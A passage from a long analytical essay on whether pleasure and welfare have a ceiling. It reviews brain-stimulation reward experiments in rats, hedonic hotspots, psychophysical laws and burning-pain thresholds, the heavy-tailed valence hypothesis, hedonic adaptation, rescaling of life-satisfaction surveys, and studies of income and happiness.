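T = Rᵃ/(Rᵃ + (P/Q)ᵃ)

R is the reward as a fraction of its maximum, F is the pulse frequency, and H is the frequency that gives half the maximum reward. T is the share of time spent working, P is the work required to earn each reward, and Q is the value of P at which the rat spends half its time working for the largest reward. The exponents g and a determine how steeply the curves rise and fall.

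Higher sensitivity lowers H, while higher gain raises Q. Suppose a rat spends half its time working for the strongest stimulation when it must work 20 seconds to earn it, so Q is 20 seconds. If a drug doubles the rat's sensitivity, half as many pulses produce the same reward, so H halves. Q stays at 20 seconds because the strongest stimulation was already producing the maximum reward. If the drug instead doubles the gain, Q rises to 40 seconds.

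Cocaine made the rats willing to do two to four times as much work. This could be because it raised the maximum reward by the same factor. But the rats would also work more if the work felt easier, and the method can't distinguish between these explanations.

This model is also in tension with the 1991 experiments. Hernandez and colleagues treat a loss of stimulated neurons as a loss of sensitivity, which should leave the maximum reward unchanged, but in the earlier experiments a stronger current raised the maximum. Both could be right at different currents. In the table above, going from 400 to 800 neurons mostly changes how many pulses the rat needs, while going from 100 to 200 triples the highest possible reward.

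### Does the rat enjoy it?

All of this concerns what rats will work for, and they might work for something without enjoying it. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, distinguish wanting, the motivation to get a reward, from liking, the pleasure of having it. They put "liking" in quotation marks when they mean only its outward signs. Newborn babies, apes and rats all lick their lips at sweet tastes, for example, and such reactions can occur without conscious pleasure.

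Much of the evidence for the distinction concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger once widely thought to produce pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two regions of the forebrain. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they reacted normally to sugar solution in their mouths. Conversely, stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, a common site for the lever experiments, made rats eat at least four times as much as usual, yet they showed no more "liking" for sweet tastes and, if anything, more disgust.

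If the rats' choices track only wanting, the plateaus are in wanting. Pleasure might have stopped growing long before, or the rats might have felt none. Berridge and Kringelbach suspect that most so-called pleasure electrodes in people gave little pleasure either. One famous patient, known as B-19, pressed his button avidly. His psychiatrist, Robert Heath, reported that it gave him feelings of pleasure but never quoted him as saying that it felt good. More recent patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a deep forebrain region involved in reward, usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. One noticed no change when the doctors switched it on, but said he planned to visit Cologne Cathedral, and did so the day after his operation.

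Shizgal agrees that behaviour does not always reflect feeling, but he thinks strong reward signals are more likely than weak ones to reach awareness. He cites heroin addicts who worked for low doses of morphine that they rated as worthless, but whose ratings matched their behaviour at higher doses. If this holds generally, lever pressing is most informative about pleasure when reward is high, which is where a ceiling would be. Edmund Rolls doubts that wanting and liking are so separate. On his theory, set out in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, whatever makes something a goal produces both the motivation to get it and the emotion on getting it. The hypothalamus experiment makes it harder to infer pleasure from behaviour, since the stimulation was strong enough to cause heavy eating without any sign of extra enjoyment. However, it shows only that the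 food tasted no better, and Berridge and Kringelbach concede that the current itself could have felt good.

Measuring "liking" directly avoids some of these problems. Hedonic hotspots are small brain regions where injecting certain drugs increases "liking" reactions. In rats, each is about a cubic millimetre, and the one in the nucleus accumbens takes up a tenth of that structure. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, list five known hotspots, spread from the front of the cortex to the brainstem, and add another at the base of the forebrain. They injected one of three drugs into the new site in 13 rats and then gave them weak sugar solution. The rats showed 173 to 198 per cent of the usual number of "liking" reactions, depending on the drug, but none before they received the sugar. Brain scans reported in *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid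 receptors* suggest that at least one of the chemical systems involved also matters for human pleasure.

The near-doubling is little evidence for or against a ceiling. Murata and Berridge used a 1 per cent sugar solution because reactions to a very sweet one might already have been at their maximum. They also tested only one dose of each drug, since repeated injections damage the site. The rats could therefore have been close to their limit or nowhere near it. An older finding is more suggestive. Stimulating the hotspot in the nucleus accumbens increases "liking" only if the hotspot in the ventral pallidum, a neighbouring region, can also respond, and vice versa. If hotspots depend on each other like this, the effects of stimulating several at once may not add up, and the least responsive hotspot could limit them all.

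### Limits on the signal and changes of scale

Whichever neurons produce pleasure, their signal is limited by how fast they can fire. It is also limited by the number of receptors, the molecules on a cell that a drug or chemical messenger attaches to. In the simplest model, the fraction of receptors filled is c/(1 + c), where c is the concentration of the drug divided by the concentration that fills half of them. Raising c from 9 to 99 therefore adds only nine percentage points. This is the function used earlier to map an unlimited scale of welfare to values below 1, but here it describes something physical. Once the receptors are full or the neurons are firing as fast as they can, a stronger input can't produce a stronger signal unless the brain itself changes, for instance by growing more receptors.

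Other cases of levelling off reflect only a rescaling of the signal. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, track the value of what is on offer and adjust to the range of values currently available. Suppose such a neuron in a monkey has a top rate of 50 impulses per second. When the best offer is two drops of juice, two drops bring it to 50. After the best offer has been ten drops for a while, it takes ten drops to reach 50, and each drop adds 5 impulses per second instead of 25. The top rate therefore signals roughly the best value currently available. An experimenter who tested only small offers might wrongly think that the neuron could not signal anything better than two drops.

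Pleasure is rescaled in the same way if it follows the firing rate, but not if it follows the amount of juice the rate represents. If it follows the rate, the best drink available feels equally good in both settings, and pleasure has a limit even though the number of drops does not. If other parts of the brain track the range and correct for it, ten drops could still feel much better than two. We can't tell which is true from recordings of the neuron alone.

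### Bliss in people

Some people with epilepsy have seizures that begin with a few seconds of bliss. The novelist Fyodor Dostoevsky had such seizures, and his friend Nikolai Strakhov recalled him saying that one could give ten years of one's life, or perhaps all of it, for a few seconds of that bliss. If we take the ten years literally and assume the bliss lasted five seconds, it would be about 60 million times as good per second as the life he would be giving up. This figure is unreliable, since people exaggerate and Dostoevsky never had to make the trade. But even if he exaggerated a thousandfold, the best human moments would be far better than ordinary ones. His remark doesn't show whether the bliss could have been stronger still.

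Electrodes could in principle answer this question for people, as they did for rats. *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* reports euphoria in two people during stimulation of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. One felt it at 3 volts on the right side and laughed that he "could do this all day". The other felt it at 2 volts on the left. To find a plateau, though, doctors would have to keep increasing the strength after a patient was already euphoric. *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* notes that side effects limit how high they can go. Side effects are a problem in rats too. Breton and colleagues trained theirs at the highest frequency that did not cause disruptive effects such as forced movements. In people, stimulation may have to stop well before pleasure reaches its ceiling.

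Some meditators can reach intense pleasure without electrical stimulation. In Buddhist practice, the jhanas are a series of deeply absorbed states, the early ones full of joy. In 2013, Michael Hagerty and colleagues reported that the nucleus accumbens, among other regions, became more active when one experienced meditator entered these states. Matthew Sacchet's research group has since scanned another expert many times as the meditator moved through the series. Such studies can show that brain activity differs between the states, but they don't increase an input step by step to see whether pleasure levels off. In the later jhanas, the joy gives way to a calm that the tradition ranks higher. Meditators may rank it higher because it feels better, or because their teachers told them to. If it does feel better, the most intense pleasure is not the best experience, and even a plateau in intensity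 would not show how good experience can get.

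## Does felt intensity stop rising as the stimulus grows?

Psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, offers a way to look for a ceiling on felt intensity without implanting electrodes in the brain. An experimenter turns up a light, a tone or a heat lamp, and people compare what they feel. A candle brightens a dark room but makes no visible difference in sunlight, so the same increase matters less when the stimulus is already strong. The field's standard laws don't support treating this as a sign that sensation is nearing a limit.

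### Slower growth without a limit

In the nineteenth century Ernst Weber found that the smallest increase people can detect is roughly a fixed fraction of what is already there. If I is the intensity of the stimulus and ΔI is the just noticeable difference, then:

ΔI/I = k

If k is 0.03, people can tell 100 from 103, but at 1,000 they need 1,030.

Gustav Fechner added the assumption that every just noticeable difference adds the same amount of sensation. Start at I₀, the weakest stimulus a person can feel. Each noticeable step multiplies the intensity by 1 + k, so n steps bring it to I₀(1 + k)ⁿ. Solving for n gives:

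n = log(I/I₀)/log(1 + k)

Sensation S is proportional to the number of steps, which gives Fechner's law, S = K·log(I/I₀). When k is 0.03, every doubling of the stimulus adds about 23 steps, whether it goes from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

In the 1950s S. S. Stevens took a different approach and asked people to put numbers on how strong a stimulus felt. Their answers roughly followed a power law:

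S = a·Iᵇ

The exponent b differs greatly between senses. Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, give values from 0.33 for the brightness of a small target to 3.5 for electric shocks to the fingertips. The target needs about eight times as much light to look twice as bright, whereas doubling the current makes a shock feel about eleven times as strong.

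The table compares the two laws with the curve u/(1 + u), which does have a limit. It uses an exponent of 1/3 for Stevens's law and sets the constants to convenient values.

| Stimulus, in multiples of the weakest detectable | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fechner's logarithm | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Stevens's power law | 2.2 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| u/(1 + u) | 0.91 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | just under 1 |

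Fechner's curve rises very slowly, but both it and Stevens's eventually pass any given level, so diminishing sensitivity alone doesn't impose a ceiling. Under both laws, sensation has a ceiling only if the range of effective stimuli is limited, because the stimulus can't get any stronger or the sense stops responding. If the strongest effective stimulus is R times the weakest, the maximum sensation is K·log R under Fechner's law and Rᵇ times the faintest sensation under Stevens's.

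### A ceiling for burning pain

Hardy, Wolff and Goodell (1947), in *Studies on Pain*, looked for the top of such a range, using themselves as subjects. They blackened a patch of forehead with India ink and heated it with a lamp for three seconds per exposure. The subject compared each test exposure with their memory of a standard one, and a difference counted as noticeable if the subject recognised it in two trials out of three. They used the forearm for the strongest exposures, which injured the skin, because blisters were easier to look after there.

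Pain began at about 220 units (thousandths of a calorie per second on each square centimetre). Near this threshold the subjects could detect an increase of 7 units, or 3 per cent. The fraction stayed about the same up to 320 units and then grew. The next noticeable step after 480 units was at 680, and beyond that more heat did not make the pain noticeably worse. Hardy and colleagues called this the "ceiling pain" and counted 21 steps between it and the threshold. Since people can rarely tell apart stimuli that differ by a single step, they made two steps their unit of pain and named it the dol, which put the ceiling at 10½ dols.

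If people had kept detecting 3 per cent increases, there would have been 38 steps between 220 and 680 units, and more above 680. So this ceiling appeared because Weber's law broke down. But the evidence for its exact position is thin. Two of the five people who compared 480 with 680 units could not tell them apart, and Hardy and colleagues mention only one person who compared 680 directly with 1,100 and felt no difference.

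Even if 680 units is right, it is a ceiling only for three seconds of heat on a small patch of skin. Exposures of 500 to 700 units raised blisters, and about 1,000 units killed the tissue. Hardy and colleagues suspected that the strongest heat disabled most of the nerve endings near the surface, leaving a deep ache from the endings below. If so, the pain stopped growing because the skin could send no stronger signal, and the brain might well have been able to produce more pain. Heating a larger area could have hurt more, much as a stronger current in the rat experiments raised the plateau by reaching more neurons. Plenty of severe pain, such as a bad headache, doesn't come from the skin.

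People are also poor judges of their own ceiling. *Studies on Pain* (Hardy, Wolff and Goodell, 1948) describes earlier sessions in which three subjects rated burns from one to ten, with ten as the worst pain they had ever experienced. They gave the strongest burns elevens and twelves, having found that they could feel more degrees of pain than they had imagined.

### One range for all the senses?

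The strongest tolerable electric shock is only about three times the current of the weakest detectable one. For hearing and sight, the corresponding ratio is at least a million. Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian (1997), in *Range of acceptable stimulus intensities*, defend the hypothesis that the felt range is nevertheless the same for every sense. The faintest audible sound and the loudest bearable one would then differ in felt intensity by the same factor as the weakest detectable shock and the strongest tolerable one.

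Suppose that every sense has a felt range of C to 1, and that the stimuli for a given sense have a range of R to 1. By Stevens's law, C = Rᵇ, and so:

b = log C/log R

The senses with the narrowest stimulus range should therefore have the highest exponents. Suppose that the felt range people find acceptable is 34 to 1, and that the loudest acceptable tone has 166 times the sound pressure of the softest. The exponent for loudness should then be log 34/log 166 = 1.53/2.22 = 0.69. For shocks, with a range of 3.2 to 1, it should be 1.53/0.50 = 3.06.

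Across 21 studies by Stevens and his associates, the exponents correlated at .935 with 1/log R, where R was the range of stimuli the experimenters used. The average felt range in these studies was 34 to 1. If the experimenters typically covered three quarters of the full range on a logarithmic scale, the full felt range would be about 100 to 1.

The correlation may also arise because people spread much the same set of numbers over whatever stimuli an experimenter gives them. This would produce a steep curve for a narrow range even if the felt ranges were quite different. In a later test, Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian had 20 observers choose their own range for each of five senses by setting the weakest and strongest stimuli they would find acceptable and reasonably comfortable. In a second session, the observers adjusted the stimulus until its felt intensity matched a given number between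 1 and 35.

| | Strongest acceptable stimulus ÷ weakest | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness | 166 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Heaviness | 13 | 1.37 | 1.42 |
| Vigour of a sniff | 7.8 | 1.72 | 2.13 |
| Force of handgrip | 7.1 | 1.81 | 1.74 |
| Electric shock | 3.2 | 3.06 | 2.62 |

The fit is good, but it could be partly an artefact. The numbers 1 to 35 span almost exactly the felt range the prediction assumes. An observer who remembered the extremes from the first session and matched them to 1 and 35 would have confirmed the hypothesis automatically. Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian therefore looked at the sense each observer judged first, before knowing how high the numbers would go, and found no reliable difference. That check is reassuring but small, with four or five observers for each of three senses.

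If the hypothesis is right, every sensation has a ceiling at around a hundred times its faintest level. Brenner (1976), in *A limit to intensity perception*, points out that if this range and the ability to tell sensations apart are both constant, a person can distinguish only a limited number of intensities on any scale. The Teghtsoonians put the smallest noticeable increase in felt intensity at about 3 per cent, which gives 156 steps from 1 to 100. The number of steps should then be roughly the same for every sense, but Hardy and colleagues found 21 for burning pain and cite about 90 for warmth and 570 for vision. These counts come from different experiments with different methods, but a 27-fold spread is hard to reconcile with one range and one step size for all the senses.

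The hypothesis is about how strong a sensation is, and none of these observers rated how good anything felt. Sweetness is closer to pleasure than handgrip is, but water can dissolve only so much sugar, so the stimulus reaches its limit before an experiment can show whether the taster's sensation has one.

### Counting steps of happiness

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed that the smallest perceivable increase in pleasure counts equally whoever feels it. He treated this as an unprovable first principle. In *Happiness Surveys*, Ng (1996) used this increase to define the util as one just perceivable increment of happiness lasting for one just perceivable interval of time. Suppose you drink a coffee over 50 seconds, and half a second is the shortest time in which you can notice enjoying it. If your enjoyment is on average two noticeable steps above neutral, the coffee is worth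 100 × 2 = 200 utils.

Ng asked 41 graduate students in Beijing to estimate the utils in a serving of a food or drink they moderately liked. The average was 413, with a standard deviation of 514. This wide spread could reflect real differences in enjoyment or difficulty using the unit.

On this measure, a person's welfare at a given moment is the number of noticeable steps between neutral and how they feel, which is always finite. That number need not have an upper limit, but if it does, there is a best level that the person's mind can reach. Welfare can't keep approaching the limit without reaching it, because improvements too small to notice don't add to the count.

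Ng argues that one person's steps must count the same as another's. The argument assumes that if at least half of the people prefer one outcome and nobody prefers the other, the first is better for society. Suppose one of Carla's steps were worth twice as much as one of Dev's. Dev gains one step, and Carla loses nine tenths of a step, which she doesn't notice. The total would fall by 0.8, since Dev gains 1 and Carla loses 1.8. Yet Dev prefers the change and Carla has no preference, so by Ng's principle society is better off. To avoid this contradiction, their steps must have equal worth.

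Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, also use just noticeable differences as a common unit but derive it from a different principle. They object that Ng's principle lets society take a cent from someone who won't notice in order to benefit someone who will, which feels like deception. Ng replies that the same transfer is also justified under their own theory if it has no other drawbacks. That is a fair reply to them, but it doesn't answer someone who doubts both theories. Suppose two people feel exactly the same at neutral and at their best, but one can distinguish twice as many levels in between. On Ng's count, her best moment is twice as good as the other person's, even though they feel the same by assumption and she seems only to be better at telling levels apart.

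Barely noticeable improvements may also differ in worth to the same person. One in a house might seem to matter more than one in a cup of coffee. Ng answers that people live in a house for years, so the comparison should cover equal stretches of time. He also says that a difference counts only if it changes how happy someone feels. He can, for instance, tell many shades of paint apart on his fence without caring which one it is.

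A harder problem is that a step near the top of the scale may be a bigger change in feeling than a step near the bottom. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of loudness but argue that pain is different. They gave 70 medical students a pain of eight dols and asked them to judge other burns as fractions of it. On average, the students rated a four-dol pain at about half and a two-dol pain at about a quarter, as expected if the steps are equal. But the comparisons stopped at eight dols, so the steps just below the ceiling were not tested.

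Zhou and colleagues explain how steps could come to be unequal. The brain's response to the same stimulus varies from one occasion to the next, and people detect a change only if the average response shifts by enough to stand out from this variation. Sensitivity at intensity s is therefore:

D(s) = |μ′(s)|/σ(s)

Here μ is the average response, μ′ is how fast it changes with the stimulus, and σ is the size of the variation. Discrimination experiments measure only the ratio D, so a large change in feeling with a lot of noise can produce the same number of steps as a small change with little noise. If the noise grows in proportion to the response, Weber's law and Stevens's law can both be true, whatever the exponent. Zhou and colleagues combined a slightly more complicated noise model with discrimination data and reproduced people's ratings of sweetness, saltiness, loudness and visual contrast,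 though they had to adjust three numbers to fit the ratings.

On this view, each step multiplies felt intensity by a constant factor. If the factor is 1.03, the first 78 steps take a sensation from 1 to 10, and the next 78 take it from 10 to 100. If 100 is the greatest possible intensity, someone halfway up by Ng's count feels only a tenth of it. Both scales have a ceiling, but how far below it someone is depends on which scale measures welfare.

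### Heavy tails

In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy claim that the most intense feelings are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and that these extremes are common enough to matter for policy. The opposing view, which they call constrained valence, is that the ratio is at most ten to one or that anything beyond that is too rare to matter.

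An online survey in 2019 tested this, with 97 respondents left after 13 likely bots or joke entries were removed. Respondents were asked for the most and second most intense pleasures they could remember, and how many times as intense the first was as the second. They were then asked the same about pain. The median answer was 2 for both. If intensity kept halving with each step down the ranking, seven steps would more than cover a factor of 100.

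The argument depends mostly on that "if". Someone whose best experiences had intensities of 10 and 5, and whose mildest had an intensity of 1, would also answer 2, though their whole range would be only ten to one. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy would reply that adults have had so many experiences that a narrow range should be crowded near the top, with the best two almost equally intense. That is reasonable if people search through hundreds of memories, but less so if only a handful come to mind.

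Gómez-Emilsson and Percy simulated people who each had 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences, and calculated the ratio of the best to the second best. In one version the intensities followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), where extremes are very rare. In the other they followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. The lognormal version matched the spread of the survey answers better in every case. However, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy rescaled all the sets of ratios to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so the match is in the shape of the spread and doesn't show that anyone's range reaches a hundred to one. They also admit that they can't rule out habitual exaggeration as the cause of a long tail in the answers.

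The same people's ratings from 0 to 10 are more convincing. For pleasure, the median scores were 9.6 for the best experience and 8.5 for the second best, a ratio of only 1.13. For both pleasure and pain, more than 85 per cent of people described a larger ratio in words than their own scores implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that the scale has a "kink". People may use it evenly up to about 8 or 9, then squeeze a tenfold increase or more into the last point or two because there are no numbers left. This would fit the burn subjects who went up to twelve, but it doesn't show how people use such scales for everyday happiness.

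They also list evidence against their view. Neurons can fire only so fast, though we don't know how high a limit this puts on felt intensity. Perceived intensity often grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, people adapt to good fortune, and extra consumption brings less and less satisfaction. The less satisfied people say they are with some part of their lives, the more likely they are to change it. This relationship is roughly linear, as one would expect if each step on the rating scale marked an equal difference in satisfaction. Intense feelings also presumably use energy, so evolution should have made them only as strong as needed to guide behaviour.

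They correctly reply that adaptation over months doesn't limit what someone can feel today. They answer the evolutionary point by saying that many reasons for pleasure or pain may occasionally coincide, so the brain needs spare capacity for those moments. That is possible, but it is a guess about what evolution would do. They also cite scales such as Schmidt's index of insect stings, on which one sting at each level is meant to equal ten at the level below. But the index records one man's judgement of his own stings, and it covers only pain, which may have a wider range than pleasure.

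None of this counts against a bound, since a range of a hundred to one, or a million to one, is still finite. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy even assume a ceiling in a thought experiment meant to show that their claim is about more than the choice of units. A participant starts neutral, and an experimenter adds pleasure in tiny amounts, scoring one point whenever the participant notices a difference. If the hypothesis is true, the final score will be higher than if valence is constrained. A final score exists only if the participant eventually stops noticing any improvement, however much pleasure the experimenter adds.

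## What do adaptation and happiness surveys show about a limit?

Hedonic adaptation is the return of felt happiness towards its earlier level, which psychologists often call a set point, after a lasting change in circumstances. Even if the effects of good fortune always wear off, this return may have nothing to do with a limit on how happy people can get. Much of the evidence for it also comes from surveys whose answers stop at 10, however happy people feel.

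### Lottery winners and accident victims

In *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 controls and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the controls and took less pleasure in everyday events. As Prati and Senik (2026) point out in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, the accident victims rated themselves significantly less happy than the controls, though still above the midpoint of the scale. The study did not find that the victims soon regained their old happiness, although popular accounts say it did.

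Even the result for the winners is weak. The study compared different people at one time, so the winners may have been less happy than the controls before they won. It also had only 22 people in each group, and a comparison that small will often miss a difference below about 0.9 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect.

Studies that follow people for years can compare each person with their own past. Richard Lucas and colleagues analysed 15 years of interviews with more than 24,000 Germans and found that people who married became more satisfied and then, on average, drifted back towards where they had started. People who lost their jobs did not fully recover, even after they found new ones. In Britain, Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found that people who became disabled regained only about 30 to 50 per cent of the satisfaction they had lost. People do adapt, but often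 only partly, and how much depends on the event. Replication Index (2026), a psychology website, adds that complete adaptation can't explain couples who are still happy together after 50 years, though some of those couples may have been cheerful before they met.

### A regulated average

Even if adaptation were complete, we couldn't infer a maximum level of welfare from it, just as we can't tell how hot a heater could make a room from the fact that a thermostat keeps returning it to 20 °C.

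If someone with a set point of 7 loses half of any gain each year, an event that lifts her to 9 leaves her at 8 after one year and 7.5 after two. If an event could lift her to 207, she would fall to 107 and then to 57. The rule describes how she returns to her set point and doesn't limit how high she can go. In *Hedonic Capital*, Graham and Oswald (2006) offer one mechanism that would produce such a return, in which people draw down a stock of psychological resources to soften the effect of bad events. That mechanism doesn't require a highest level of happiness either.

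Adaptation limits how much a single event can add to lifetime welfare. A gain of 2 points that halves every year adds at most 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 point-years, however long the person lives. But other good events can follow, and a person whose welfare returns to a set point above neutral gains something every year even without such events. Lifetime welfare could therefore grow without limit if there were no limit on how long people could live.

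Some psychologists think that adaptation protects people from extreme emotional states. If so, people can presumably experience states well outside their usual range, since otherwise adaptation would have nothing to protect them from.

### An evolutionary reason to adapt

One theory links adaptation to an upper limit on happiness. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, by the economists Rayo and Becker (2005), treats happiness as a measuring instrument that evolution has shaped to help people choose. In its example, a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit picks the option with the highest expected happiness, under two constraints. Her happiness must stay between fixed bounds, say 0 and 1, and she can't rank two options whose expected happiness differs by less than some small amount.

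A case without luck, where the smallest difference in happiness she can notice is 0.05, shows why this favours adaptation. If happiness rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for a hundred pieces, each piece adds 0.01, and she can't tell a tree with 52 pieces from one with 55. If happiness instead rises from 0 to 1 between 50 and 60 pieces, each piece in that range adds 0.1, and she can easily tell which tree is better. But when the season improves and every tree has more than 80 pieces, they all make her equally happy. So the steep part of the curve has to move up with the harvest, much as some neurons rescale to the rewards on offer.

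With luck included, and as the smallest noticeable difference shrinks towards zero, the best curve becomes a single jump:

V(y) = 1 if y ≥ ŷ, and V(y) = 0 if y < ŷ

Here y is the harvest and ŷ is the reference point, which equals the harvest she should expect if she chooses as well as possible. If conditions persist from day to day, yesterday's harvest is the best guide to today's, so she gets used to whatever she has. If the weather affects everyone, her neighbours' harvests help show whether her own harvest is due to good choices or good weather, so she compares herself with them. In one version of the model, she even gets used to their success, because her reference point is her own last harvest plus the latest change in her neighbours' average. If she always gathers 50 pieces and the neighbours go from 50 to 60 and stay there, her reference point jumps to 60 and then returns to 50.

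Rayo and Becker derive the jump, the moving reference point and the comparison with neighbours, but they assume the bounds, arguing that a brain has a finite number of neurons. They explain in a footnote that they need the bounds because happiness could otherwise be α·y, and the hunter-gatherer would overlook only differences in expected harvest smaller than 0.05/α. If α is 1,000, that is 0.00005 of a piece of fruit. A steep enough line would make her choices almost perfect at every level of harvest, so she would have no need to adapt.

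The fact that people adapt is some evidence for a theory that predicts adaptation, and so for the theory's premises, including the existence of a bound. But the support is slight when other theories predict adaptation too. And since the model gives the same results for any finite bounds, people's ceiling could be just above their best moments so far or a million times higher.

The single jump is also too extreme if taken literally, because the hunter-gatherer would be as happy as she can be whenever she does at least as well as expected, which is half the time if luck is evenly balanced. Rayo and Becker show that the curve becomes smoother and S-shaped if states far from some neutral level are physically demanding. *Adaptive Cardinal Utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2022) develops a later model in which people again adapt because their ability to make fine distinctions is limited.

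### What does a 7 mean?

Whole countries also seem to adapt. In many, average reported life satisfaction has stayed roughly flat through decades of economic growth, although richer people report more satisfaction than poorer people at any one time. The economist Richard Easterlin explained this by a hedonic treadmill, in which people's aspirations rise with their incomes and cancel the gain.

Prati and Senik explore another explanation, which they call rescaling. A common survey question asks people to place themselves on a ladder from 0 to 10, where 10 is "the best possible life for you". If the best possible life improves, someone who feels better than before may still choose the same rung. Let h be how satisfied a person really is, measured on the original ladder. Their answer is then:

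reported score = (h − k)/d

The number k is how far the whole ladder has moved up, and d is how much it has stretched. Someone whose true level is 8 reports 8 at first, 7.3 if the ladder stretches by 10 per cent, or 6 if it instead moves up by two points.

The treadmill and rescaling can produce exactly the same answers over time, so Prati and Senik also use people's ratings of their past lives. In 1959, Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average. In 1964, another sample rated their current lives at 6.81 but their lives five years earlier at only 5.92, which is 0.66 below the 1959 rating. Memory probably explains a little of this gap, since people in a separate survey underrated their lives of two weeks before by 0.12. If the remaining 0.54 comes from rescaling, then 6.81 in 1964 is equivalent to 7.35 on the 1959 ladder.

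Prati and Senik link such comparisons together up to 2008. If the ladder only moved, satisfaction roughly doubled. If it only stretched, the average American in 2008 stood at 17.2 on the 1959 ladder, well above the 10 that people in 1959 had used for the best possible life. In that case, the top of the ladder was not an upper limit on satisfaction.

These numbers depend on assumptions that Prati and Senik consider implausibly extreme, because they attribute everything to rescaling and nothing to adaptation. Easterlin would reply that when people think back five years, they recall having had less money and judge that life by today's aspirations, rather than recalling how they felt. The chain also has nine links, so an error of 0.1 points in the memory correction at every link would add up to 0.9 points if the ladder only shifted. Prati and Senik tried corrections up to five times as large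 and still found a rise, but that doesn't answer Easterlin's objection.

They also asked 1,627 Americans whether their idea of the best possible life had changed in five years. It was higher for 42 per cent, the same for 38 per cent and lower for 20 per cent. The question gave the example of someone whose idea of a perfect income had gone up, which may have nudged people towards "higher", but some people's standards probably did change. In Ukraine, the average rung was the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. After Prati and Senik correct for rescaling, satisfaction falls by about two rungs, which is more plausible than the war having no effect.

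The correction doesn't always give believable results. In a German panel from the 1980s, people reported a fall of 0.15 points in the year they had a child. Correcting for a stretching ladder turns this into a gain of 0.20, but it also shrinks the effect of losing a husband or wife from −0.60 to −0.04. Only 70 people in the panel were widowed, so this last estimate is very imprecise, but it is still a reason not to treat the corrected scores as the true ones.

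### Are the steps equal?

People may also not treat the step from 3 to 4 on a life satisfaction scale as equal to the step from 8 to 9. Kaiser and Lepinteur tested this for a later version of *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), using an April 2026 online survey of 1,127 people in the United States and Britain. After rating their life satisfaction, people moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. Kaiser and Lepinteur score the answers from 0, for equal steps, to 1, for a scale on which a single step covers the whole distance. The average was about 0.17, and about 36 per cent said they had meant the steps to be exactly equal.

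Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mildly non-linear. It may be less mild than it sounds, because someone for whom five of the ten steps are three times as large as the other five would also score 0.17. But people depart from equal steps in different ways, without much pattern, so the departures partly cancel out in averages. Kaiser and Lepinteur also reproduced 73 economics papers on well-being. They found that departures of the size they measured could almost never reverse the direction of a main finding that was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but could substantially change how bad unemployment looks compared with a loss of income.

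Treating the answers as roughly linear seems reasonable for ordinary differences in life satisfaction. But the test can't measure anything beyond the scale. The sliders for 0 and 10 were fixed, so people could show only how they divided the distance between them. Someone could use equal steps up to 10 and later have a year that deserved a 15. The test also doesn't cover the most intense experiences, which people may well squeeze into the last point or two.

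### Does happiness level off with income?

In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported from more than 450,000 survey responses that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then stopped rising. In 2021, however, Matthew Killingsworth reported that average happiness among 33,391 employed Americans kept rising with the logarithm of income well beyond $200,000. He had prompted them on their phones to say how they felt at that moment.

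Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) looked separately at less happy and happier people within each income group. The table shows how steeply happiness rose with log income at different points in the lower part of the happiness distribution.

| Position in the happiness distribution | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
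|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (among the least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25th percentile | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th percentile | 1.26 | 1.21 |

As income rose above $100,000, happiness levelled off only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent. At the median it kept rising at about the same rate as before, and at the 85th percentile it rose faster.

Killingsworth and colleagues attribute the plateau found in 2010 to the survey's questions, which asked people whether or not they had felt happy, enjoyed themselves or smiled a lot the day before. Suppose three people say yes whenever their happiness is above 5, and they are at 4, 6 and 8. Two say yes. If all three gain 2 points, all three say yes, and a further gain of 20 points each would not change the results. High earners in 2010 already had 89 per cent of the maximum score for positive feelings, so the questions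 could still identify unhappy people but could hardly tell the happy ones apart.

The reanalysis also has weaknesses. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that the reanalysis took the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it from the new data. The method also allows happiness to jump at the threshold, which makes a change of slope there harder to interpret. All these comparisons are between richer and poorer people at one time, so they don't show how a rise in income would affect anyone's happiness.

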